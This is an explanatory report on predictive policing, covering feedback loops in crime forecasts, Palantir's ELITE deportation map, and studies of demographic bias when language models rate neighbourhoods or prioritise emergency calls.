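A learner that observed neighbourhoods A and B equally would estimate A's share of crime as λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B), where λ_A and λ_B are their crime rates. In the urn model, a neighbourhood with more balls gets more visits as well as more records, so the model counts the past twice. If the rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, B has 52% of the crime, but Ensign and colleagues proved that B's share of visits tends to 100%, however many balls each neighbourhood starts with.

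The proof does not show how long this takes. A rough calculation that ignores chance suggests that B's share would take more than 180 years to reach 60%, starting with 50 balls of each colour and making one visit a day. The loop runs faster when the crime rates are further apart, when each visit turns up more crime and when old records expire. Ensign and colleagues included all three in a simulation of two Oakland neighbourhoods, with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, to imitate PredPol's limited window of past data. A split proportional to the crime rates would have sent 57% of patrols to the first neighbourhood, but over 1,000 simulated days the urn model shifted to sending all patrols there.

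### Correcting for where police went

One remedy suggested by the formula is to record discoveries less often in the places police visit more often. After each discovery, somebody draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the two drawn balls differ in colour. Here is the arithmetic for 1,000 days with the 60:40 urn and equal rates.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 600 | 400 |
| Crimes found (10% of visits) | 60 | 40 |
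| Chance of recording each one | 40% | 60% |
| Crimes recorded | 24 | 24 |

The new records now show equal crime. More generally, if x is A's share of visits, the urn gains a red ball with probability x λ_A (1 − x) and a black one with probability (1 − x) λ_B x. Both probabilities contain the factor x(1 − x), so new balls arrive in the true ratio of λ_A to λ_B and eventually outweigh the starting error. With rates of 10% and 11%, B's share settles at 52%, its true share of crime.

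The method loses information by discarding 52 of the 100 discoveries in this example, and it would discard 82 if visits were split 90:10. A department could instead keep every discovery and weight each one in inverse proportion to the chance of a visit, as survey statisticians do when they have sampled some groups more heavily than others.

The correction changes the records and leaves the forecasting formula alone, so a department could apply it to software whose inner workings it cannot see. Ensign and colleagues tried it on a copy of PredPol's published model, using Oakland drug data. Over 300 simulated years, the split of patrols between two neighbourhoods varied wildly without the correction and fluctuated noisily around the right value with it.

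To apply the correction, a police force would need to know which records came from patrols and how likely a visit to each place had been. It would also have to assume that the crimes officers find on each visit reflect the true crime rate. If officers searched twice as many people per visit in one place as in another, the correction would treat the extra discoveries as evidence of more crime there. Ensign and colleagues accept that their solutions may fail when records do not track true crime rates.

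### What happens when residents report crimes

Most forecasts of burglary and car theft rely on reports from victims, which arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues added these to the urn. Let w be the weight on discovered crimes and 1 − w the weight on reported ones, with both types matching the true rates. On average, each day adds

w x λ_A + (1 − w) λ_A to A, and w (1 − x) λ_B + (1 − w) λ_B to B.

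The share settles where A's part of the additions equals x. The table applies this to an invented case in which B has twice as much crime as A (20% against 10%), so B should receive two-thirds of patrols.

| Weight on discovered crimes | B's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0% | 66.7% |
| 10% | 67.5% |
| 50% | 73.2% |
| 90% | 91.1% |
| 100% | 100% |

Giving any weight to discovered crimes sends too many patrols to B, so Ensign and colleagues conclude that reports weaken the feedback loop without removing it. But the excess is less than one percentage point when discoveries carry a tenth of the weight. A burglary forecast should therefore be far less prone to runaway feedback than a drug forecast, as long as the reports are accurate. In Bogotá, reports were inaccurate because reporting rates differed between districts, and that error would persist even without a feedback loop.

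### Drug records in Oakland

The best-known study of this feedback loop used drug offences, because police records of them depend almost entirely on where police look. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) compared Oakland's police records for 2010 with an independent estimate of drug use. The estimate combined a 2011 national health survey that asked people about drugs with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents matching the city's make-up.

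Estimated drug use was spread across the city roughly in line with population, but police records were concentrated around West Oakland and International Boulevard. These two areas, whose residents are mostly non-white and low-income, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the records for every day of 2011 to see which grid squares it would have flagged. Black residents would have lived in targeted squares at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in all groups. Low-income households would also have been targeted disproportionately.

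That disparity involved no feedback, since the simulated patrols had not changed any records. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac repeated the simulation but added 20% to the observed crimes in every targeted square and fed the larger numbers into later forecasts. Over the year, the predicted crime rate in targeted squares came to exceed the rate elsewhere by more than it did with the original data.

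The first result is stronger because it uses real records and a survey that police did not run. In the second, the researchers chose the 20%, so the simulation shows how the model responds to extra discoveries but not how many extra discoveries patrols make. If the increase always applied to the original count, as the description suggests, a square's records could never be more than a fifth too high. The simulation would then show amplification, but not the urn's winner-takes-all result. Amplification of that size may still matter. Semsar and colleagues describe a 2017 study by PredPol's co-founder Jeffrey Brantingham in which adding 10% more crimes to the data noticeably shifted the model's estimates.

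The comparison of maps also has a weakness, because it places drug use where users live, while police arrest people where they find them. Lum responded in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where she worked, that about 65% of the incidents were for possession and that most drug use takes place indoors. The remaining third or so, which includes dealing, may well cluster on particular streets. The 200-fold gap probably includes some real differences in public drug crime, though it is hard to believe that they explain most of it.

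### The objection that PredPol did not forecast drug crime

PredPol said it used neither drug offences nor arrests to make its predictions. The law professor Andrew Ferguson called the Oakland study hypothetical for that reason and because the city did not use the software. Isaac and Lum replied in *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race*, published in The Appeal, that they had chosen drug crime because health surveys offer an independent measure of it. No similar benchmark exists for burglary or robbery. They said their argument applied to any model trained on police records, because police do not learn of crimes evenly across a city.

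Isaac and Lum also disputed that drug forecasting was far-fetched. A team led by PredPol's co-founder George Mohler had won prizes in a National Institute of Justice contest whose categories included street crime, which covered drugs, gambling and prostitution. *Human in the Loop*, Isaac's doctoral dissertation (2018), cites an email to the San Francisco police in which a PredPol lobbyist listed "drug crime" among the things the company predicted. Oakland had budgeted $158,400 for PredPol over two years, but cancelled after an internal committee found no credible evidence that it reduced crime. The Markup later found thousands of drug-related predictions in Piscataway, New Jersey, which settles the dispute in Isaac and Lum's favour for at least one customer.

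The scientific part of the objection still holds. Ensign and colleagues' own results imply that the loop should be much weaker for crimes that victims report, and most PredPol forecasts were for those. Brantingham and colleagues argue that any loop in reported crime would send police to places where residents are already calling for them. They are more pessimistic about forecasts based on arrests or on offences that officers have discretion to enforce. According to Akpinar and colleagues, the developers also reply that critics assume patrols uncover crime, when their purpose is to deter it. If patrols deter more crime than they uncover, recorded crime in a patrolled area falls and the next forecast sends fewer officers there.

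### Three hundred simulated days in Baltimore

The Baltimore simulation that compared PredPol with one-month and one-year density maps also tested whether the older methods have the same problem. Semsar and colleagues ran each method 20 times in eight settings: 40 or 400 officers, all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and with or without reports from residents.

Each method started with a full record of earlier crimes. After the first day, its new data included only crimes that simulated officers detected or, in half of the settings, that residents reported. One officer detected half of a neighbourhood's crimes on average, and two detected 75%. Residents reported 40% of crimes everywhere, a figure based on national reporting rates.

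On average, PredPol was often the fairest method as well as the most accurate. The gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in police presence relative to crime was smallest under PredPol in six of the eight settings, and largest under the one-year map in seven. PredPol also spread patrols most evenly among individual neighbourhoods in six. These averages don't show how the gaps changed over time, so the next table gives the number of settings in which each gap widened over the 300 days.

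| Gap that widened | PredPol | One-month map | One-year map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between individual neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Between Black and White neighbourhoods, police relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Between Black and White neighbourhoods, share of police | 4 | 2 | 2 |

In most settings, the gap between individual neighbourhoods also grew faster under PredPol than under the maps, and it usually changed slowest under the one-year map. The racial gap in police share changed fastest under the one-month map. Semsar and colleagues attribute the one-year map's stability to its long history, which dilutes each new discovery. PredPol used as much history but gave extra weight to recent crimes, which may be why it reacted more.

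Whether PredPol's patrols drifted towards Black or White neighbourhoods depended on the crimes in the data. With aggravated assaults alone, they drifted towards Black neighbourhoods. With all crimes, they drifted towards White ones in most settings, and the neighbourhoods PredPol most often over-policed included Mount Vernon and Canton, which are mostly White. Semsar and colleagues call a neighbourhood over-policed when its share of police exceeds its share of recorded crime. Racial gaps narrowed when patrols that had started out skewed towards one group's neighbourhoods moved towards the other's, so a longer run might have opened a gap in the opposite direction.

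The simulation probably overstates the loop. It gives an officer the same 50% chance of noticing a burglary as a street robbery, although burglars try not to be seen and a neighbourhood is much bigger than a patrol box. If reports and detections are independent, sending one officer to an unpatrolled neighbourhood raises the share of crimes recorded from 40% to 70%. The simulated patrols also deter no crime, although deterrence would work against the loop. On the other hand, the uniform reporting rate leaves out the uneven reporting that distorted forecasts in Bogotá, and treating Baltimore's records as a full account of its crime hides any bias already in them.

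None of the eight settings gave the methods complete records throughout. A run with complete records would have shown how patrols moved because crime shifted with the seasons, and so how much of the drift came from feedback. Semsar and colleagues recommend that cities run simulations like theirs before adopting a system, and adding this comparison would make those simulations more informative.

### Is the bias in the data or the model?

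Lum blames the records. "The algorithm did exactly what we asked; it learned patterns in the data," she said in Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*. She has also said that any reasonable model would have made similar predictions from Oakland's data. Akpinar and colleagues' results support her view, since a simple moving average made much the same errors as a PredPol-type model.

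Chapman and others reached the opposite conclusion in a 2022 study that Semsar and colleagues discuss. They ran PredPol's method on invented crimes scattered at random, sending police to the ten highest-ranked areas, and clearer hot spots appeared within 48 simulated days. Because the data held no historical bias to learn, they blamed the model. But when they removed the feedback from the random data, no hot spots formed. Semsar and colleagues object that this changed the data, not the model, and that some concentration was inevitable with police in only ten areas. They think both the data and the model matter, because in Baltimore different methods gave different results on the same data, and changing the crime type could reverse the direction of PredPol's drift.

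In the urn model, crime rates are equal and the officer is honest, so every record is accurate. The error comes from treating the records as a fair sample when the forecast decided where to collect them. Changing the formula may speed up or slow down the loop, as in Baltimore, but even a better formula will keep learning from a skewed sample if it ignores where police went.

The rule for assigning patrols also matters. If A has 10% crime and B has 11%, a rule that always picks the top-ranked place sends every patrol to B on the first day, even without a feedback loop. So boxes that hardly move, like those in Los Angeles, are not evidence of feedback by themselves.

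### What researchers have measured in a real system

The proof applies only to the urn model. The Oakland and Baltimore feedback loops are simulations in which researchers chose how strongly patrols would change the records. In the Los Angeles trial, arrests nearly doubled inside the software's boxes, but the forecasts used reported burglaries and vehicle crimes, so most of those arrests could not have influenced the next day's boxes.

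Jabri came closest to measuring a feedback loop in use, because she estimated how sending a box to officers changed the records in that box. Recorded serious crime fell. Most of those crimes went into the forecast, so a patrol would usually have made the place look safer and lowered its ranking, the opposite of a runaway loop.

Calls about shots fired, which the department also fed into the software, went the other way, rising by 0.5 to 0.6 per 1,000 box-shifts. Jabri suggests that residents may be readier to call when police are nearby, or that officers hear the shots themselves. The increase was statistically significant, but its exact size is doubtful because the estimate exceeds the average number of such calls in the boxes, 0.49. So reports are not entirely independent of patrols. Isaac's dissertation cites a 1998 study of 26 large American cities that found a small effect in the same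 direction, with 10% more officers per resident associated with a 1.5% rise in the rate at which victims reported household thefts.

Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback loop depends on which crimes a department forecasts. Recorded traffic incidents also seemed to rise in the boxes, and they would send patrols back to the same places if the software counted them. She did not trace the changed records into later forecasts, so her study does not show whether the boxes moved as a result.

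## Where do language models enter these tools, and how do they judge places?

The forecasts in the field trials used the date, type and location of each recorded crime. A language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, can also work from a tip, a warrant or the transcript of an emergency call. American immigration officers already use tools in which language models sort tips and extract addresses. There is no good public evidence that a police force lets a language model choose which neighbourhoods to patrol, but experiments suggest how a model might judge neighbourhoods.

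### Five points of entry

A language model can affect where officers go without drawing a map or forecasting a crime.

| Task | How it could change where officers go | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting tips and calls | Officers reach "urgent" cases sooner | In use for immigration tips; experimental for emergency police calls |
| Extracting addresses | A wrong or old address puts the wrong building on the map | In use by immigration officers |
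| Rating or ranking places | Commanders send more patrols to places with poor ratings | Experimental |
| Answering an officer's question | The officer goes where the answer suggests | Possible with any chatbot; no documented use for choosing patrol areas |
| Drafting police reports | The draft affects what enters the records behind later forecasts | In use |

*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 federal report that American emergency call centres were already using AI to sort non-emergency calls, though some of these systems may not be language models. Staff shortages make these tools attractive. In a survey of 774 call centres, one in four dispatch positions was vacant between 2019 and 2022.

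Guey and colleagues also cite a 2024 study relevant to officers' questions, in which researchers showed language models surveillance footage and asked whether to call the police. The models' answers were inconsistent and varied with the neighbourhood's demographics.

In 2024, Axon, a maker of body cameras, introduced Draft One, a tool that writes a first draft of an officer's report from the camera's audio. If such drafts led officers to record more minor offences, they could strengthen the feedback loop in forecasts that use those offences.

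### ELITE, a map of people

ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification and Targeting for Enforcement) is a map that the data company Palantir built for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). It shows officers potential deportation targets and does not forecast crime. Officers can open a dossier on each person. According to the ACLU, a civil liberties group, the dossier includes a name, photograph, date of birth and the number the government assigns to an immigrant. The fullest early account is 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, a January 2026 news report based on internal ICE material, procurement records and sworn testimony.

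ELITE draws addresses from several sources, including the Department of Health and Human Services, the immigration service USCIS and CLEAR, a commercial database. It gives each address a confidence score between 0 and 100, based on its source and how recent it is. 404 Media gives examples of 98.95 and 77.25. A score of 77 would be most useful if about 77 of every 100 addresses with that score were correct. ICE could check this by comparing scores with what officers found at the door. IBTimes UK puts Palantir's contract for ELITE at $29.9 million.

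An ICE deportation officer, identified in court records as J.B., described the tool under oath in Oregon in December 2025. According to 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE*, J.B. compared it to Google Maps and said officers would not go to a house with one pin and a 10% chance that the person lives there, but would instead "go to a more dense population".

Suppose 30 people on the map have an address in the same apartment building, and each has a 10% chance of still living there. If those chances are independent, there is a 96% chance that at least one still lives there, and the expected number is three. At a house with a single pin and a 90% chance, there would be at most one person to arrest. By this reasoning, an officer who wants to make many arrests would choose the building, even though about 27 of the 30 people would no longer live there. Another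 ICE agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day.

The Oregon case concerned arrests in Woodburn on 30 October 2025. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* summarises Judge Mustafa Kasubhai's February 2026 opinion. ELITE's map showed people with an "immigration nexus", which could mean any past contact with the immigration authorities, even for someone who had since become a citizen. The judge highlighted testimony that the leads were "generally speaking" not accurate.

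Agents went to a Woodburn apartment complex after receiving intelligence from ICE's Portland office. One of them called the site "target rich" because several vehicles there belonged to people with a criminal or immigration nexus. They followed a van whose registered owner was on a target list, but did not confirm who was driving. The judge concluded that officers had targeted the town because many agricultural workers lived there. Biometric Update infers that ELITE helped officers decide where to go. This fits J.B.'s testimony, but the outlet's account does not show that officers used the map to choose this complex.

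The judge ordered ICE to stop making warrantless immigration arrests in Oregon unless the arresting agent first found probable cause that the person was likely to escape before anyone could get a warrant. The order restricts arrests rather than the use of the map, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. The government appealed. On 2 November 2026 the judge ruled that officials had "consistently failed" to follow the order, according to Habeas Dockets' docket for *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*.

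### What the language model does in ELITE

ELITE does use language models, but the public record describes a narrow role for them. According to *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, an entry in the 2025 AI inventory of the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, commercial language models extract addresses from criminal records such as rap sheets and warrants. Those documents are hard to read and have no standard format. FedScoop, which covers federal technology, also reported this use. The models became operational on 7 June 2025, almost five months before the Woodburn arrests.

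Neither account shows a language model calculating the confidence score, ranking areas or recommending a raid. The reported testimony also doesn't show whether the inaccurate leads came from the model's mistakes or from out-of-date records. Officers could go to the wrong home even if the model copied an address correctly, because the address itself might be old.

DHS first presumed that ELITE was "high-impact", the federal label for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. It then decided that ELITE was not, arguing that the AI only produces standardised addresses, which officers check before they act. DHS applied the label to 35 of its law enforcement uses of AI in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

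That account describes the model's task fairly but understates how addresses matter on this map. If officers go where the pins are dense, each added address makes a police visit nearby slightly more likely, even if nobody acts on that lead. Checking a lead before an arrest protects the person named in it more than the neighbours, whom officers may already have stopped. Because rap sheets exist only for people police have arrested, they probably add the most pins where past enforcement was heaviest.

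### Sorting tips and emergency calls

ICE also uses a language model on tips from the public. According to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, since May 2025 the model has written a short English summary of each web tip, whatever its original language. It also recommends a case category from a fixed list. Analysts can find urgent cases faster and read the summary before the details. DHS classifies the tool as not high-impact. An analyst still reviews each tip, but a mistaken category could delay an urgent case or speed up a trivial one.

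Guey and colleagues tested whether details about a person's identity affect this kind of sorting. They asked 11 models to act as police dispatch assistants and assign each emergency call a priority level from 1 (no officer needed) to 5 (an immediate specialist response). The scale came from a dispatch protocol that American call centres use. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and DeepSeek V3.2.

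The researchers wrote 15 pairs of call transcripts. In the five pairs about religion, one version mentioned Islamic dress or a Muslim name and the other did not. In the five about race, one version described the suspect as a Black man and the other gave no race. In the five about gender, the caller, victim or suspect was a woman in one version and a man in the other. Everything else, including the location, stayed the same. Each model rated every version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin Chinese, for a total of 19,800 ratings.

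The measure of bias was the average rating for one version minus the average for the other. In the six pairs about violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage-taking, the average size of the difference was 0.015 levels. In the other nine, which included loitering and an abandoned bag, it was 0.207, the same as moving about one call in five by a full level. All 34 differences of at least half a level came from these more ambiguous calls.

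The direction varied. The table shows the average change across the 11 models.

| Call | Detail added or changed | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man leaves a bag in a subway station | Muslim identity | +0.39 | +0.23 |
| Man with a backpack loiters near a monument | Muslim identity | −0.23 | −0.26 |
| Caller followed home at night | Victim is a woman, not a man | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Caller followed home at night | Suspect is a Black man | −0.22 | −0.11 |
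| Drunk man harasses people outside a bar | Suspect is a Black man | +0.12 | +0.06 |

The differences depended heavily on the model and the language. Averaged over all calls, they were largest for DeepSeek (0.27) and smallest for Llama 4 Maverick (0.03). A few models caused most of the drop for the monument call, where Claude's rating fell by 1.7 levels in English and 2 in Mandarin. In Mandarin, gender differences were about twice as large as in English, while racial differences were about half as large and not statistically significant.

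Guey and colleagues suggest that models may have assigned lower urgency when the suspect was Black because developers trained them to be especially careful about explicit mentions of race. But they didn't test a version that described the suspect as white, so the effect could come partly from adding any description at all. Testing a neutral detail, such as a green jacket, would have shown how easily an irrelevant change shifts the urgency level of a borderline call. The 30 repetitions also used only ten different opening and closing phrases, with the models' randomness turned off, so the published p-values probably make the results look more certain than they are.

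The audit has no correct answers to compare the ratings with, and it does not show that dispatchers would follow them. Human dispatchers also struggle with ambiguous calls. Guey and colleagues cite an analysis of 515,155 calls in which dispatchers classified 93% of in-progress incidents accurately but only 83% of others. Because the location was the same within every pair, the audit cannot show whether a model would give a call from one neighbourhood a higher priority than the same call from another.

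### Rating neighbourhoods by name

In *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) asked seven language models to rate how safe it is to walk alone at night in each of 186 neighbourhoods, 77 in Chicago and 109 in Los Angeles, on a scale from 1 (extremely dangerous) to 10 (extremely safe). They gave each model the neighbourhood's name, its coordinates or both.

Instead of relying only on a model's top answer, the researchers used the probability p(k) that it gave to each number k:

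r = Σ k p(k) / Σ p(k)

A model that gives a 60% probability to a score of 4 and 40% to a 5 gets a weighted average of 4.4. These averages show small differences between neighbourhoods that whole-number scores would hide.

Most models gave nearly every neighbourhood the same rating when they were given only its coordinates. In Chicago, the standard deviation of ratings across neighbourhoods was at most 0.13 points for six of the seven models, compared with 0.20 to 1.67 when they were given the name. For the seventh, GPT-4o, it was 0.67 with coordinates and 1.49 with the name. Smaller models did not appear to use the coordinates to identify the neighbourhood.

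When given neighbourhood names, models tended to rate those with more recorded violent crime as less safe, with rank correlations from −0.38 to −0.80 in Chicago. But for all seven models, adding the name lowered the rating more in neighbourhoods with more Black residents in Chicago and more Hispanic residents in Los Angeles.

In Chicago, the share of Black residents and the violent crime rate are so closely correlated (0.75) that Nguyen and Lin could not separate their effects. In Los Angeles, where a better test was possible, they fitted a regression for each model relating its rating to violent crime, income and the share of Hispanic residents. They also matched 28 pairs of neighbourhoods with similar crime rates, one at least 50% Hispanic and the other at most 25%.

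| Model | Correlation with violent crime | Change in rating per standard deviation more Hispanic residents | Average gap in the 28 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.40 | −0.06 | −0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.12 | −0.19 | −0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.38 | −0.62 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | −0.44 | −1.19 |
| GPT-4o | −0.73 | −0.49 | −1.87 |
| DeepSeek V4 | −0.70 | −0.52 | −2.30 |

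On average, every model rated the more Hispanic neighbourhoods in the pairs as less safe. With coordinates alone, the gap was close to zero for every model except GPT-4o. Based on the regression, GPT-4o-mini would rate a neighbourhood that is 78% Hispanic 1.14 points lower than one that is 11% Hispanic with the same crime rate and income. That is about as large as the difference crime alone makes between its ratings of the city's safest and most dangerous neighbourhoods.

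### Could real danger explain the gap?

Income explains some of the gap. The pairs match on crime but not on income. In the regression, which controls for income, DeepSeek V4's gap between the 11% and 78% neighbourhoods is 1.35 points, compared with 2.30 in the pairs. The effect of Hispanic share was still statistically significant for all seven models.

The crime measure may also miss some of the danger. Nguyen and Lin counted violent crimes per resident, including attacks by partners, which are a poor guide to the risk of walking alone at night. If victims in Hispanic neighbourhoods report crimes less often, as victims in some Bogotá districts did, two neighbourhoods with the same recorded crime rate may not be equally safe.

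The researchers checked whether the models' ratings reflected patterns of police activity. They compared homicide, which almost always enters the records, with offences such as trespassing, whose recording depends more on where officers go. At a given level of trespassing and similar offences, all seven models rated Los Angeles neighbourhoods with more homicide as less safe. At a given level of homicide, the models did not rate neighbourhoods with more trespassing and similar offences as less safe. This is good evidence that the models do not simply rate heavily policed places as less safe, though the Los Angeles data contain few offences of the kind that depend on police presence. It does not rule out uneven reporting of other violent crimes.

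How well known a neighbourhood is does not explain the gap either. It did not shrink in any model after controlling for each neighbourhood's Wikipedia page views and how often its name appears in a large collection of training text.

Two further tests, run only on GPT-4o-mini, make demographic associations a more likely explanation. In one, Nguyen and Lin asked about each neighbourhood as if it were in the other city, for example "the Englewood neighborhood of Los Angeles" for Englewood in Chicago. The ratings changed little, with a correlation of 0.89 between the true and swapped versions, so the model seemed to respond more to the name than to the place.

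They then told the model where each neighbourhood ranked in its city for crime. In Chicago, the correlation between the share of Black residents and the drop in rating caused by the name weakened from −0.50 to −0.33. In Los Angeles, the equivalent correlation for Hispanic residents strengthened from −0.59 to −0.68, and ratings were still significantly lower in more Hispanic areas after accounting for the stated crime rank. Accurate statistics may therefore not stop a model from using its associations with a name. Removing the name would not fully solve the problem, because the models' information about crime also came largely from the name.

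A police department has little reason to accept that trade-off. It already holds the crime records, so it could get the information about crime by counting them, without the model's associations. The risk is greater when an officer asks a chatbot about an area in plain language, or when a model reads neighbourhood names in tips and call transcripts while doing another task.

Models that were better at telling a city's real neighbourhoods apart also tended to show larger demographic effects. The correlation was strong in Los Angeles (−0.94) when Nguyen and Lin measured this ability by whether models could identify which part of the city a neighbourhood was in, but weaker in Chicago (−0.47, not significant). Only seven models were compared. Part of the pattern may be mechanical, since a small model that gives almost every place the same rating can show little bias.

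Six of the seven models date from 2024, and developers have released much stronger ones since. The only recent model, DeepSeek V4, had the largest gap in the matched pairs, so there is little reason to assume newer models are free of the problem. The dispatch audit used more recent models but did not vary the neighbourhood. Its racial cue was also explicit, and a model trained to be careful with the words "Black man" may still judge a neighbourhood unfavourably because of its name.

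## Which earlier findings hold for tools that use language models?

Earlier findings that came from the police records or from what officers did should still hold for tools that use language models, because replacing the software changes neither. These include the warnings about unreported crime, feedback loops and displacement. Researchers need to measure again whatever depended on the forecasting model, including accuracy, bias and stability.

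| Earlier finding | Where it came from | Likely to hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts miss crime that victims do not report (Bogotá survey) | Records | Yes |
| Officers' discoveries send them back to the same places (urn model) | Records and patrols | Yes, if the tool reads new police records |
| Property crime may move to nearby streets (Bogotá experiment) | Patrols | Yes, for similar patrols |
| Patrols can reduce violence with few arrests (Pittsburgh) | What officers did | Yes, for similar patrols |
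| The software's boxes caught about twice as many crimes as the analysts' (Los Angeles) | Forecasting model | Unknown |
| The racial mix of arrests was about the same for both (Los Angeles) | Partly the forecasting model | Unknown |
| The software's boxes hardly moved (Los Angeles) | Forecasting model | Unknown |

A "yes" means that the effect should still exist, although its size may change.

### Records and patrols

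The finding about unreported crime holds most clearly, because changing the model made little difference to the errors in the Bogotá simulation. A language model that reads the same records will also miss the burglaries that nobody reported. It could read tips as well, but people also choose whether to send those.

Feedback loops could also form through the documents that police give a language model, even though developers generally fix its parameters before release, so it does not learn from each day's events. If officers go to a block that the model chose and record several trespassing offences there, including those reports in its input for the next ranking makes it more likely to choose the same block again. How quickly this happens will depend on the model, as it did in the Baltimore simulation.

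Offenders react to a patrol car whatever software sent it, so the evidence on displacement should apply to similar patrols sent by tools that use language models. What officers do when they arrive still matters just as much. In *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) brought together 30 British police officers, community representatives and academics to judge 13 uses of AI. All three groups that rated hot spot mapping called it a medium risk. They accepted the idea of mapping, but objected to using arrest data and to treating more arrests as the goal. Both objections apply equally to a tool that uses a language model.

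### Accuracy, bias and stability

ETAS is fairly easy to check, because anyone with its three estimated values and the crime records can work out why a cell made the top 20. A language model has billions of parameters, none of which represents the risk on a particular street. Its answers also depend on its training text, which an audit of local police data would not cover. That text is a likely source of the lower ratings for Hispanic areas in the neighbourhood-rating study.

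The accuracy of language models' crime estimates can vary by model and city. In *Enhancing the Socioeconomic Understanding of Foundation Models with Urban Mobility*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models the coordinates of small census areas and a summary of the shops, offices and other places in each. They asked for a crime estimate from 0.0 to 9.9 for each area, then used rank correlation to compare the models' ordering of the areas with recorded crime, where 1 would mean a perfect match.

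| City | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4 | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Chicago | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| New York | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

The newer model performed almost the same as the older one in Boston and New York but gave worse estimates in Chicago. Ridge regression, a simple statistical method that learned from local crime counts, did better than both language models in two cities and much worse in the third. A good result in one city is therefore weak evidence that a method will work in another. The study estimated overall crime levels rather than forecasting crime for a particular shift, so its figures are not comparable with the hit rates from Los Angeles.

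A new version can also change how a model handles thin evidence. *Kierston & KierstonBench* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) simulated about 125,000 residents of Allentown, Pennsylvania, and the phone, payment and number-plate records they would leave behind, because real investigations rarely establish the full truth needed to score a model. In five tasks, 16 language models had to find the person responsible for a crime such as a shooting or an abduction. None of the 80 attempts succeeded. The models gave wrong answers in 53, declined to answer in 26 and produced no answer in one.

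OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got all five tasks wrong, while its successors GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol declined all five. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and its successor Opus 5.5 both got all five wrong. A police force that tested GPT-5.6 Sol would have learned little about how its replacement behaves, though each model tried each task only once.

Even the same model may give inconsistent ratings. Nguyen and Lin used a single hosting company for DeepSeek V4 because different hosts ran different compressed versions, which rated identical prompts differently. When they reworded their safety question in ten ways, the smallest model gave a constant rating under four of the wordings. But the main effects did not reverse direction for any model that gave usable answers.

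These changes make past decisions hard to reconstruct. Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, point out that police may not have recorded the version and settings they used, or the version may no longer be available. They suggest fixing the wording of prompts in advance, which would remove one source of variation.

### Written reasons

Prediction boxes came without reasons, but a language model can write a paragraph justifying each place it recommends. *AutoGen Driven Multi Agent Framework for Iterative Crime Data Analysis and Prediction* (2025) gives an example in which a model predicted more crime in the neighbourhood of Parkdale because of its unemployment, low incomes and "transient population". The passage reads like an analyst's report but contains no crime figures for Parkdale.

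It is uncertain whether such reasons would change what officers do. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested whether police officers defer to AI advice or mainly accept advice that confirms what they already think. According to *New publication about the influence of (explainable) AI on police officers' judgment* (2023), a summary of the results by the research project ALGOPOL, officers trusted the system's recommendations only when these matched their own judgement. They kept to their own judgement otherwise, even when the recommendations came with explanations.

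Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, studied the choice of patrol areas directly. Twelve retired Dutch officers and 180 members of the public read mock police notes, picked a hot spot, saw an AI assistant's choice and then made a final decision. The assistant gave some of them no explanation and gave others one in text, graphics or both. Officers who saw both reported an average trust of 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other officers. No type of explanation helped officers or the public judge when to follow the advice. Officers chose correctly in about four of the eight rounds.

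The difference in trust could be due to chance, since there were only about three officers per type of explanation and the larger public sample did not show it. The researchers also had to decide in advance which hot spot was "correct". They wrote the explanations from a template, without a language model.

The two police studies together suggest that officers are unlikely to obey a ranking blindly. The greater danger is that a written reason for the ranking will strengthen a belief they already hold. If a model repeats a neighbourhood's bad reputation, an officer who believes it may take the model's output as independent confirmation. University of Queensland (2026) reports a similar concern from researchers who work with English police forces and have not yet published their study.

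Sources attached to an answer can be persuasive even when the answer is wrong. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions, first alone and then with a language model's answer and citations. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model's help. But when the model gave a wrong answer to a question they had answered correctly, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the citations supported the model, and in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The counts are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the gap.

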